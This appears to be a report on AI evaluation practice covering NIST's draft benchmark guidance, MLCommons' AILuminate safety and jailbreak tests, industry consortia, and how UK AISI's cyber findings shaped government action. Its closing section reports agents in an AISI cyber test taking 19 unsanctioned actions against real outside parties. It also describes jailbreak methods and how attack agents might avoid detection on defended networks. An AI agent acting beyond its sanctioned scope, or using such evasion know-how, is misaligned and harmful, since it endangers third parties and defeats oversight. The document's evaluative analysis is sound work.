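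### NIST's draft guidance and the case for measuring reliability

CAISI has tried to turn these lessons into general advice in AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST published a draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. The draft recommends that evaluators first define what they want to know and choose suitable benchmarks. They then design the procedure, write the code, run the test and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results statistically, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports.

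Only some of this is routine at the institutes. The draft encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. The Princeton researchers had measured the reliability of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, testing whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

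An agent could often handle a broken connection but fail when someone reworded the same request. The researchers therefore want evaluators to run every task several times, reword the instructions, introduce faults and ask the agent how confident it is. They consider repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

McFadyen and colleagues define reliability differently from the Princeton researchers, which is why the two groups seem to disagree. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks, but they count how often a model solves a task that it can solve at all. By that measure, a model that improves from one success in five attempts to three has become more reliable. It has not by the Princeton researchers' standard of consistency, because its result is harder to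 predict.

The kind of reliability that matters depends on the decision. A hospital buying an agent to handle prescriptions needs consistency, and a model that is right 90% of the time may be acceptable only if a pharmacist checks its work. An official worried about attackers cares more about the model's best result in many attempts. The Princeton proposal is therefore most useful to buyers and less useful to institutes that test for misuse. The evidence is also preliminary because it comes from only a few benchmarks.

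The Princeton researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. Some tasks in a customer service test had wrong answer keys, so agents that were confident and correct appeared overconfident. When the researchers removed those tasks, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved.

Human baselines help evaluators judge whether a score is high or low. A model that scores 10% may be doing badly, or it may be doing better than most experts. NAAIMES advises evaluators to make sure a baseline is statistically sound, which is difficult when experts are scarce and a task takes days. The 20 hours a human would need to complete "The Last Ones" is an estimate, so comparisons with it are approximate.

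### What the International Network has agreed

CAISI hosted a meeting of the network's members in San Diego in December 2025 (CAISI, 2026). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement. Most are about clear aims, repeatable methods, quality checks and honest reporting of uncertainty. Members also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, and that tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

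Members left five questions open. Two were whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, and how flexible a standard report form should be. The other three were what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, and how to test a complete product instead of the model alone.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that three institutes gave at a second meeting, in Seoul in July 2026. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision that a test will inform and which results would change it, then running quick tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible except dangerous details, such as biological data and ways around safeguards. Singapore's institute describes how to test a whole system in a realistic environment.

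The network also completed its first practice document in July. NAAIMES recommends using a handful of tasks to explore how a model behaves, 70% to 80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings, and the rest only for the final score. Evaluators should score every model's answers by the same rules, but they may have to word the prompts differently to get each model's best performance. They should also compare early results with published ones, because a company that hosts a model may run a degraded version of it.

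The document does not cover safeguard tests, uplift studies or how to interpret results, and for agents it mostly refers readers to other guidance. The institutes have therefore agreed most fully on their simplest tests, but officials now worry most about what agents can do. The network plans to work on agents next.

### What a range without defenders can show

Even a test with no bugs, no cheating and a generous token limit may not measure what officials care about. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers have in mind, and external validity is how well its results hold in the real world. The two are easy to confuse in a cyber range such as "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

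The range is a reasonable test of whether an agent can plan and carry out a long attack. The agent has to explore a network, collect passwords and keep track of its progress over 32 steps, which it cannot do by recalling facts. The range is a weaker test of whether the agent could take over a defended company, because it does not test whether the agent can avoid being noticed, which is a large part of the job.

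If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each suspicious action, independently of the others, an agent that takes 100 such actions has a 37% chance of going unnoticed (0.99 to the power of 100), and one that takes 300 has about a 5% chance. A higher token limit allows more trial and error, which raises the score on an undefended range but could get the agent caught on a real network. An agent that scores lower but takes fewer suspicious actions might therefore be more dangerous.

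On a cyber range with no active defenders, an agent's failure is more informative than its success. An agent that cannot finish an attack there, even with plenty of tokens and good tools, would probably also fail at the same attack against active defenders. Success shows only that the network would depend on its defenders to stop the attack. Even failure is not completely reassuring, because a real network may have an easier way in, and a skilled criminal could help the agent past the step where it got stuck.

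Institutes can check how much the lack of defenders on a cyber range affects results by running the same models on several ranges. AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, when the 2026 incident occurred, and by December it had ranges with stronger defences. If the models rank in the same order with and without defences, the simpler range is still good for comparing them, even if its completion rates are far higher than they would be in a real attack. A health ministry would have to stage a mock attack on a particular hospital to learn how quickly it would notice an intruder.

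## Evaluations produced by industry consortia

Testing a model as thoroughly as AISI does takes experts, time and usually the developer's help, so an institute can examine only a few models. Companies have built language models into thousands of products, most of which no government tester will ever examine. The people who make and buy these products need a cheap, standardized test that is easy to repeat after each update.

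An industry consortium is a standing group of companies, often with academics and non-profits, that builds tests or shares testing methods. Each member saves the cost of building its own test, and buyers can compare products using the same test. In December 2024 the consortium MLCommons launched a safety test called AILuminate. MLCommons president Peter Mattson said that companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

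MLCommons grew out of a group that began measuring the speed of AI systems in 2018. It is a non-profit whose board includes academics and both small and large companies. Before AILuminate, it tested its methods on a trial version with 43,090 test items. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* warned against using that version to judge the safety of real systems.

### What AILuminate tests

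AILuminate measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives harmful answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0. The testing software sends the chatbot one message (a prompt), records one reply and moves on to the next prompt. The prompts cover 12 hazards.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
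| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (medical, legal, financial and electoral) |

The contextual hazards are harmful in some products but not in others, so a company can leave them out if they don't apply.

A written standard defines which answers count as violations. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but not enable, encourage or endorse one. It may repeat common knowledge, as a search engine would, but not turn scattered facts into a plan of action. For specialised advice, the standard requires only a disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could therefore recommend the wrong dose of a medicine and still pass if it told the user to consult a doctor.

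The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in English, divided into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set. Developers can use the practice set to find and fix problems. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for the grades. It has published a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can swap into the official set if models seem to have learned the current ones.

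The prompts imitate two kinds of user with bad or self-destructive intentions. One asks for harmful material directly, and the other knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The prompts don't imitate an expert attacker who studies each refusal and adapts the next message. Ghosh and colleagues expect such an attacker to get many more harmful answers.

### The graders and their errors

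Each system gives 12,000 answers in the official test, too many for people to mark every time. A group of language models therefore judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample. MLCommons uses several models because a single model might favour its own developer's products. To train some of the models, it had people mark sample answers from several AI systems, with three votes on each answer.

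MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses as graders or how it combines their verdicts. A developer with access to the graders could build them into its product to block every answer they would reject, and get a perfect score without making the product perfectly safe.

Graders can pass a harmful answer (a false safe) or fail a harmless one (a false unsafe). Ghosh and colleagues tuned theirs to keep false safes rare, which led to a high rate of false unsafes. They consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in the results.

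For a later jailbreak test, MLCommons used a different grader and published its error rates. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) applied their attack methods to 921 items with known correct verdicts. The grader passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and failed 29.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers had tried four other graders, including one that failed only 1.3% of harmless answers but passed 84.8% of harmful ones.

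These error rates cannot hold for every kind of answer. If the grader wrongly marked 29.7% of all harmless answers as violations, even a perfectly safe chatbot would have a violation rate of 29.7%. Yet three systems had violation rates of 7.7% or less when the same grader marked their answers to ordinary prompts. The grader probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts than on attacks, so its error rate on one test is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

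### How a violation rate becomes a grade

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. The top grade, Excellent, requires a score of 0.1% or lower, which allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 answers. The other four grades depend on how the system compares with a reference.

MLCommons sets the reference using "accessible" systems, those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference is the worse score of the two such systems that do best on the test. The table shows the grade boundaries. Its last column comes from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, whose published boundaries imply a reference score of about 15.4%.

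| Grade | Violation rate divided by the reference rate | Violation rate if the reference is 15.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Does not apply | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | 0.5 or less | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

Suppose a chatbot gives 144 harmful answers to 1,200 prompts, a violation rate of 12%. Dividing 12 by 15.4 gives 0.78, so its grade is Good.

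The same chatbot could get a lower grade later without changing. If better small models reduced the reference rate to 6%, its ratio would be 12/6, or 2, and its grade would fall to Fair. The standard therefore rises as the industry improves, but buyers can't compare grades from different years. MLCommons requires companies that advertise a result to state the test version and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

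Ghosh and colleagues argue that the comparison with a reference also reduces the effect of grader error, because the same graders mark the reference systems. This is only partly true, because graders who wrongly fail harmless answers push all the relative grades towards the middle. Suppose they fail 5% of harmless answers, and the reference system's true violation rate is 4%. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% should get a Very Good, but its measured rate would be about 6% and the reference's about 9%, a ratio of 0.68, so it would get only a Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 14% should get a Poor, but its measured rate would be about 18%, so it would get a Fair.

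If the graders wrongly fail more than one in 1,000 harmless answers, even a perfectly safe system will usually miss the 0.1% limit for an Excellent rating.

The first English results, in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, covered 15 systems from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer has to know which set-up MLCommons tested. Gemma 2 9B, a small model that anyone can download, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the grades are a poor guide to how capable a model is.

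### Languages, jailbreaks and agents in 2026

MLCommons added French in February 2025. By mid-2026 it had tested 109 models across all its AILuminate benchmarks, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Hindi was still in development. MLCommons described Chinese as both available and still in development on the same page.

Adding a language requires cultural knowledge as well as translation. The original prompt suppliers could use machine translation with human revision, but they had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 new Hindi prompts each on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists. Even the English standard strongly reflects one culture, since an international team wrote it to fit American norms.

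In October 2025 MLCommons published a draft (version 0.5) of a test that measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. The test first sends a system 1,200 ordinary AILuminate prompts. It then disguises the same requests with known attack methods, such as role-play or a switch of language, and sends them again. The *resilience gap* is the difference between the percentages of acceptable answers in the two rounds. A system that gives acceptable answers to 80% of the ordinary prompts and 60% of the disguised ones has a gap of 20 percentage points.

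Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models this way, and every one did worse under attack. Thirty-five got a lower grade, including six that fell by two grades. They also tested five models that accept images. In those tests, the harm often appears only when the picture and text are combined, as when a photograph of a bleach bottle accompanies the question "Should I drink this?"

MLCommons tested only open-weight models and did not name them, its usual policy for unfinished benchmarks. It had planned a full version for early 2026 but still described the test as a draft on its website in June 2026. MLCommons warns that the grader's error rates make the draft unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

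A fixed list of attacks also understates what a persistent attacker can do. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the firm PRISM Eval had a program adjust its prompts based on the target model's responses. The program's success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on another, so a fair test of resistance may have to adapt to each model.

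Work on agents is at an earlier stage. In May 2025, MLCommons helped host a meeting of 34 organisations about testing them. According to MLCommons (2025), participants had to decide which test results they would need before launching a hypothetical agent that could place orders or issue refunds. A year later, a working group was still developing a standard for agents.

### The Frontier Model Forum

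The Frontier Model Forum is a much smaller group, made up of leading AI developers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. While AILuminate covers everyday products, the Forum concentrates on the severe risks that institutes also test for, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. The Forum does not grade its members' models.

The Forum has published a series of technical reports on managing these risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) states that the Forum and the AI Safety Fund have together allocated more than $10 million for research. Some of this money supported the Virology Capability Test, which measures how much a model knows about practical work with viruses. This test is much closer to an institute's work than AILuminate is, but the trial by Hong and colleagues showed that a high written score does not prove practical uplift.

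In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses and worrying new abilities in their models, and about threats from people trying to misuse them. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes.

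These exchanges could prevent harm, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But they are confidential, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account of how useful they are. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments and civil society, but only companies signed the 2025 agreement. An institute may therefore never learn of a weakness that one developer reports to the others.

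### The NIST consortium

The US government formed its own consortium alongside its institute. NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the group started work in January 2024. Members include state and local governments, non-profits and large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. They contribute staff, data, products or models under research agreements with NIST.

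On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, lists six task groups:

- Drafting standards for testing AI systems, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies.
- Developing tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- Identifying gaps in the science of evaluation.
- Studying misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models, together with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.
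- Designing templates for documenting data, models and tests.
- Sharing methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks.

FedScoop described the changes as part of a trend away from safety. The new name and greater emphasis on innovation and adoption support this reading. But NIST also restarted the chemical and biological group, which works on one of the most serious risks institutes test for.

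The consortium's output is harder to judge than its plans. NIST expected work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests much of it had stopped. Most of the six groups are meant to produce methods, standards and templates, and the consortium does not grade models.

NIST has tried to stop companies from presenting consortium membership as a sign of its approval. Members must limit their public statements about the consortium to an agreed text, which makes clear that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products there.

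### The AI Verify Foundation

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit that develops open testing tools with companies and other contributors. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, owns it outright, so it is not independent of the state. This combination of government ownership and industry help is almost the reverse of the arrangement at MLCommons.

The AI Verify Foundation's main product, AI Verify, combines a framework of principles with software for testing AI systems against them. The framework is consistent with those of the EU, the OECD and the US, so a company that sells in several countries may be able to reuse some of the results. The foundation also helped MLCommons develop AILuminate and led work on its Chinese version. It has since tested real products in an assurance pilot.

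IMDA also makes tests with individual companies. In November 2026, it and the US firm Scale AI released a benchmark on Singapore law. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, reports that they tested 19 models on 1,860 legal scenarios. Some scenarios leave out important facts, which a good model should notice and ask about. Singapore's courts and law firms need to know how well a model handles Singapore law, which a global benchmark would be unlikely to cover in such detail.

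### How governments have used consortium work

Governments have helped to write consortium tests, most clearly AILuminate, which MLCommons developed with a state-owned foundation in Singapore. The AILuminate paper's many authors include a staff member of the European Commission's AI Office and employees of NASA and US national laboratories. Their participation does not show that their employers adopted the test.

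France's national measurement laboratory, LNE, co-hosted the 2025 meeting on agents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists AILuminate in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. A catalogue entry helps people find a test but does not show that anyone has used it.

The Frontier Model Forum has had some success presenting its ideas to US officials. On 12 May 2026 it published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a paper on the difference between routine information sharing and formal incident reports. Two days later, a NIST workshop included a presentation with the same title. The NIST slides had a section on the Forum's scheme. In June the Forum also gave evidence to a congressional subcommittee on cyber security.

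The UK institute has worked with the EvalEval Coalition to make benchmark results easier to reproduce, as Avijit Ghosh describes in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (2026). The coalition is a research group that studies how people evaluate AI, and is not an industry body in the same sense as the Forum.

There is no public record in any of these cases of a government restricting, buying or approving a model because of its AILuminate grade. The UK and US institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench, a university benchmark, rather than on a consortium's test. This is unsurprising, because an institute learns little about what a model could do for an attacker by testing whether it refuses simple requests.

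### Whether members write their own exam

The main objection to industry-built tests is that companies help write tests for their own products, as they do at MLCommons. The AILuminate paper lists staff of NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind among its main authors, and Mattson, one of the working group's three chairs, works at Google. Even without seeing the questions, members could make the test easier by leaving out difficult subjects or setting a low standard for a pass.

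MLCommons' first safeguard is to keep the official prompts secret. It bought them from three outside suppliers, so its members did not write them. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) adds that no tested model gets advance access to the prompts or the graders.

Keeping the official prompts secret stops developers from simply memorising them, but the practice prompts come from the same pool, so a developer can still train on 12,000 very similar examples. That may make a product safer, but it may also teach the product to recognise a certain style of question. A company that hosts its own model could also keep a copy of every official prompt, as it could with an institute's secret tasks. MLCommons bans developers from tuning a system to refuse the test's topics selectively, and those who cheat risk permanent exclusion, but it relies partly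 on developers' own declarations to enforce its rules.

Mixed membership is a second safeguard. The working group is open to anyone and made its design decisions by consensus, and the other two chairs are academics. A company would therefore find it hard to write a rule that favoured only its own model. Rules that suit all the large developers are a greater danger, because outside members have fewer staff to argue against them. A public consultation on the standard might also have brought in people with no product to sell, but MLCommons did not hold one.

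The third safeguard is publication. Anyone can read the standard and the grading formula, and the software that runs the test is open source. But outsiders can't examine the official prompts or the graders, which are the parts most likely to contain a hidden bias. Inspect Evals has the opposite problem, since anyone can check its published tests but developers can also train on them. A national institute could help by inspecting AILuminate's prompts and graders in confidence and having people regrade a sample of the answers. This would take far less work than testing every product itself.

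None of these safeguards deals with companies that stay out of the results. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for its French report but were left out because the providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. NVIDIA's omission is awkward because the paper's first author works there. Companies that sponsored the first release could also choose to have their systems included. MLCommons deserves credit for naming the missing systems, but a buyer should not assume that the published grades represent the whole market.

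The objection therefore applies more strongly to the rules for taking part than to the questions. The results don't suggest that MLCommons made the test easy for its members, since no system got an Excellent and most of the large developers' products got only a Good. But a hard test is much less of a risk to a company that can withdraw a bad result.

### Good grades and dangerous capabilities

AILuminate measures how often a system gives harmful answers, while an institute's capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. A model that could design a weapon but always refused would get an excellent grade for its answers about weapons. A model that refused every request would too, because AILuminate does not penalise unnecessary refusals.

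The two kinds of result can differ widely, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version that Anthropic released in October 2024 was one of the four systems that AILuminate graded Very Good. Weeks earlier, the UK and US institutes had reported that they could get past the same version's safeguards in most cases. The results are compatible because AILuminate used simple requests and the institutes used jailbreaks. But an official who saw only the grade would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to a determined attacker.

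Some systems also pass because they are not capable enough to do harm. In an MLCommons pilot test that used images, commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, compared with up to 14% for open ones. Some of the open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the question. A more capable successor might understand it and give a harmful answer, unless its developer had also improved the safeguards.

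AILuminate's overall grade can hide a serious weakness in one area. Weapons account for only 1,000 of the 12,000 official prompts. If a system gave harmful answers to 100 of them, a tenth of the category, this would add just 0.8 percentage points to its overall violation rate. The separate weapons grade would reveal the problem, so it is worth checking first. AILuminate has no such grade for cyber attacks, which it includes under non-violent crimes with theft, fraud and drug offences.

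MLCommons acknowledges that its tests "only have negative predictive power". A grade of Poor is good evidence that a product's safeguards are weak, since even simple requests got past them. A grade of Very Good shows only that these prompts did not expose a serious weakness in the version tested, and it does not apply to altered copies of an open-weight model such as Gemma 2 9B.

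## From findings to government action in the United Kingdom

AISI cannot enforce its findings, so they have an effect only when someone with authority, money or a large audience takes them up. These have mostly been ministers, AI developers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their computers.

### Ministers, the NCSC and research partners

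AISI has had an unusually direct route to the Prime Minister. In December 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Someone in both jobs can pass on a worrying result before AISI publishes it. But such advice is private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a test result changed a minister's mind.

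The NCSC has a much larger audience than AISI. Roughly, AISI measures how well models attack networks, and the NCSC tells the people who run networks what to do about it. In September 2025 the two bodies examined whether AI companies could handle reports of weak safeguards the way software companies handle reports of security flaws. In spring 2026 they published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI, according to AISI's list of updates. AISI also consults the NCSC when it builds harder cyber ranges. In 2024 AISI claimed this kind of cooperation as one advantage of state-backed evaluators, because they can use national security information in their tests.

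Research agreements with companies are a slower route to action. Under a December 2025 agreement, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind share data and publish together on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and the effect of AI on the economy. AISI says the UK government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to cooperate with it, which is different from promising to act on its findings. AISI also does research for other parts of government. In early 2026, it ran a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit on how much AI models increase productivity in common workplace tasks.

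### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Most of AISI's publications cover one model or one method, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of results on more than 30 systems. The report, written for governments, industry and the public, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The table shows some of the main changes.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
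|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level completed | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more completed | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tests | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Time an expert needed to break a leading system's biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

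The self-replication tests cover skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power. AISI warns that these tests are easier than real self-replication. The last row compares two systems released six months apart. The result is encouraging for those two companies' defences, but AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some recent systems still failed against simple methods that anyone could look up.

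In biology, AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. This is a large effect, but it was measured on a written task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants did the laboratory work themselves, and AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks. An official who knew only one of these results would be misled about the risk.

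The figure most useful for planning is the length of cyber task that models can complete without help, measured by how long an expert would need. AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months and described that as an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 AISI had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring did substantially better than even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Tasks become almost three times as long in a year if the doubling time is eight months, and almost six times as long if it is 4.7 months. A ministry that based a three-year security plan on the eight-month figure when it was published would have prepared for much slower progress than AISI was measuring two months later.

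The government welcomed the report warmly. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg quotes an official statement that it puts "evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI". This statement praises the report but does not announce a decision that depends on it. In November 2026, the Prime Minister read AISI's views aloud to members of parliament from a letter he had received. AISI's updates up to late October 2026 include many newer results on single subjects, but no second edition of the report.

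### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its evaluation on 13 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so the model would probably have done better with a higher limit.

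The model did not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since the test had barely measured that ability.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. For more detailed help, it referred them to the NCSC and its Cyber Essentials scheme, which sets out basic protections against common attacks. Security experts were already giving the same advice before the test, but the result made it more urgent.

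A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Completing "Cooling Tower" was more important for officials, because no model had done it before and it removed most of the reassurance they could have taken from the April test.

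AISI had also written in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and that it would build defended ones. This plan was the most direct consequence of the evaluation and led to the test that the NCSC used in December.

### The warnings of late 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to the summary of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed and urgent investment is needed. The summary does not mention an AISI test. The warning is consistent with what AISI had found about Mythos Preview, but that is not evidence that the findings led to the warning. The NCSC also has its own evidence from real attacks.

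AISI's influence is much easier to see in what the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question him about policy, on 30 November. The day before, Burnham had received a four-page letter from AISI, which the government published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he reads out two passages from the letter. In the first, AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the second, it wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

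According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also included AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before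 the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Burnham told the committee that his intervention had come from AISI, but in the same answer he also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The timing suggests the letter did not prompt the intervention. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. A Cabinet committee and a set of principles are unlikely to have been prepared in a single day. AISI had probably been giving similar advice for some time, and the letter put it in a form he could quote.

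Some of the other measures he listed had different causes. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigations were still under way, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had made it possible. The Budget had already promised another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A real attack on a ministry can persuade a government to spend money more easily than a simulated attack can, even if the simulation gave an earlier warning.

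The clearest link between a test and public guidance came the next day. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no route its designers had left open on purpose. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI compared these results with its April result for Mythos Preview to show how quickly cyber ability had advanced.

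The NCSC responded on the same day and cited the test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it also urged them to revisit their risk assessments. AISI had consulted the NCSC while building its harder ranges, so the agency already knew about the test and could judge what the result meant.

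AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Organisations still have reason to follow the advice quickly. OpenAI published its documentation for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, anyone could download a model of similar cyber ability between January and April 2027. A hospital that waits until its next yearly security review to follow the advice may act too late.

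### The testing incident of July 2026

The government said in its press release for the Frontier AI Trends Report that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 test runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs included such an action. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and some later agents used what it had left behind.

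AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than technical barriers.

AISI blamed its own set-up as well as the models. It had left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, and it had not told the agents what they must not do online. Its general security monitoring could not block an agent's actions as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. This is only a partial explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected such incidents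 were publicity for the developers' new tools. AISI's account does not fit that suspicion well, since much of it describes AISI's own mistakes.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. The pause overlapped with the weeks in September when it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs tests and their environments.

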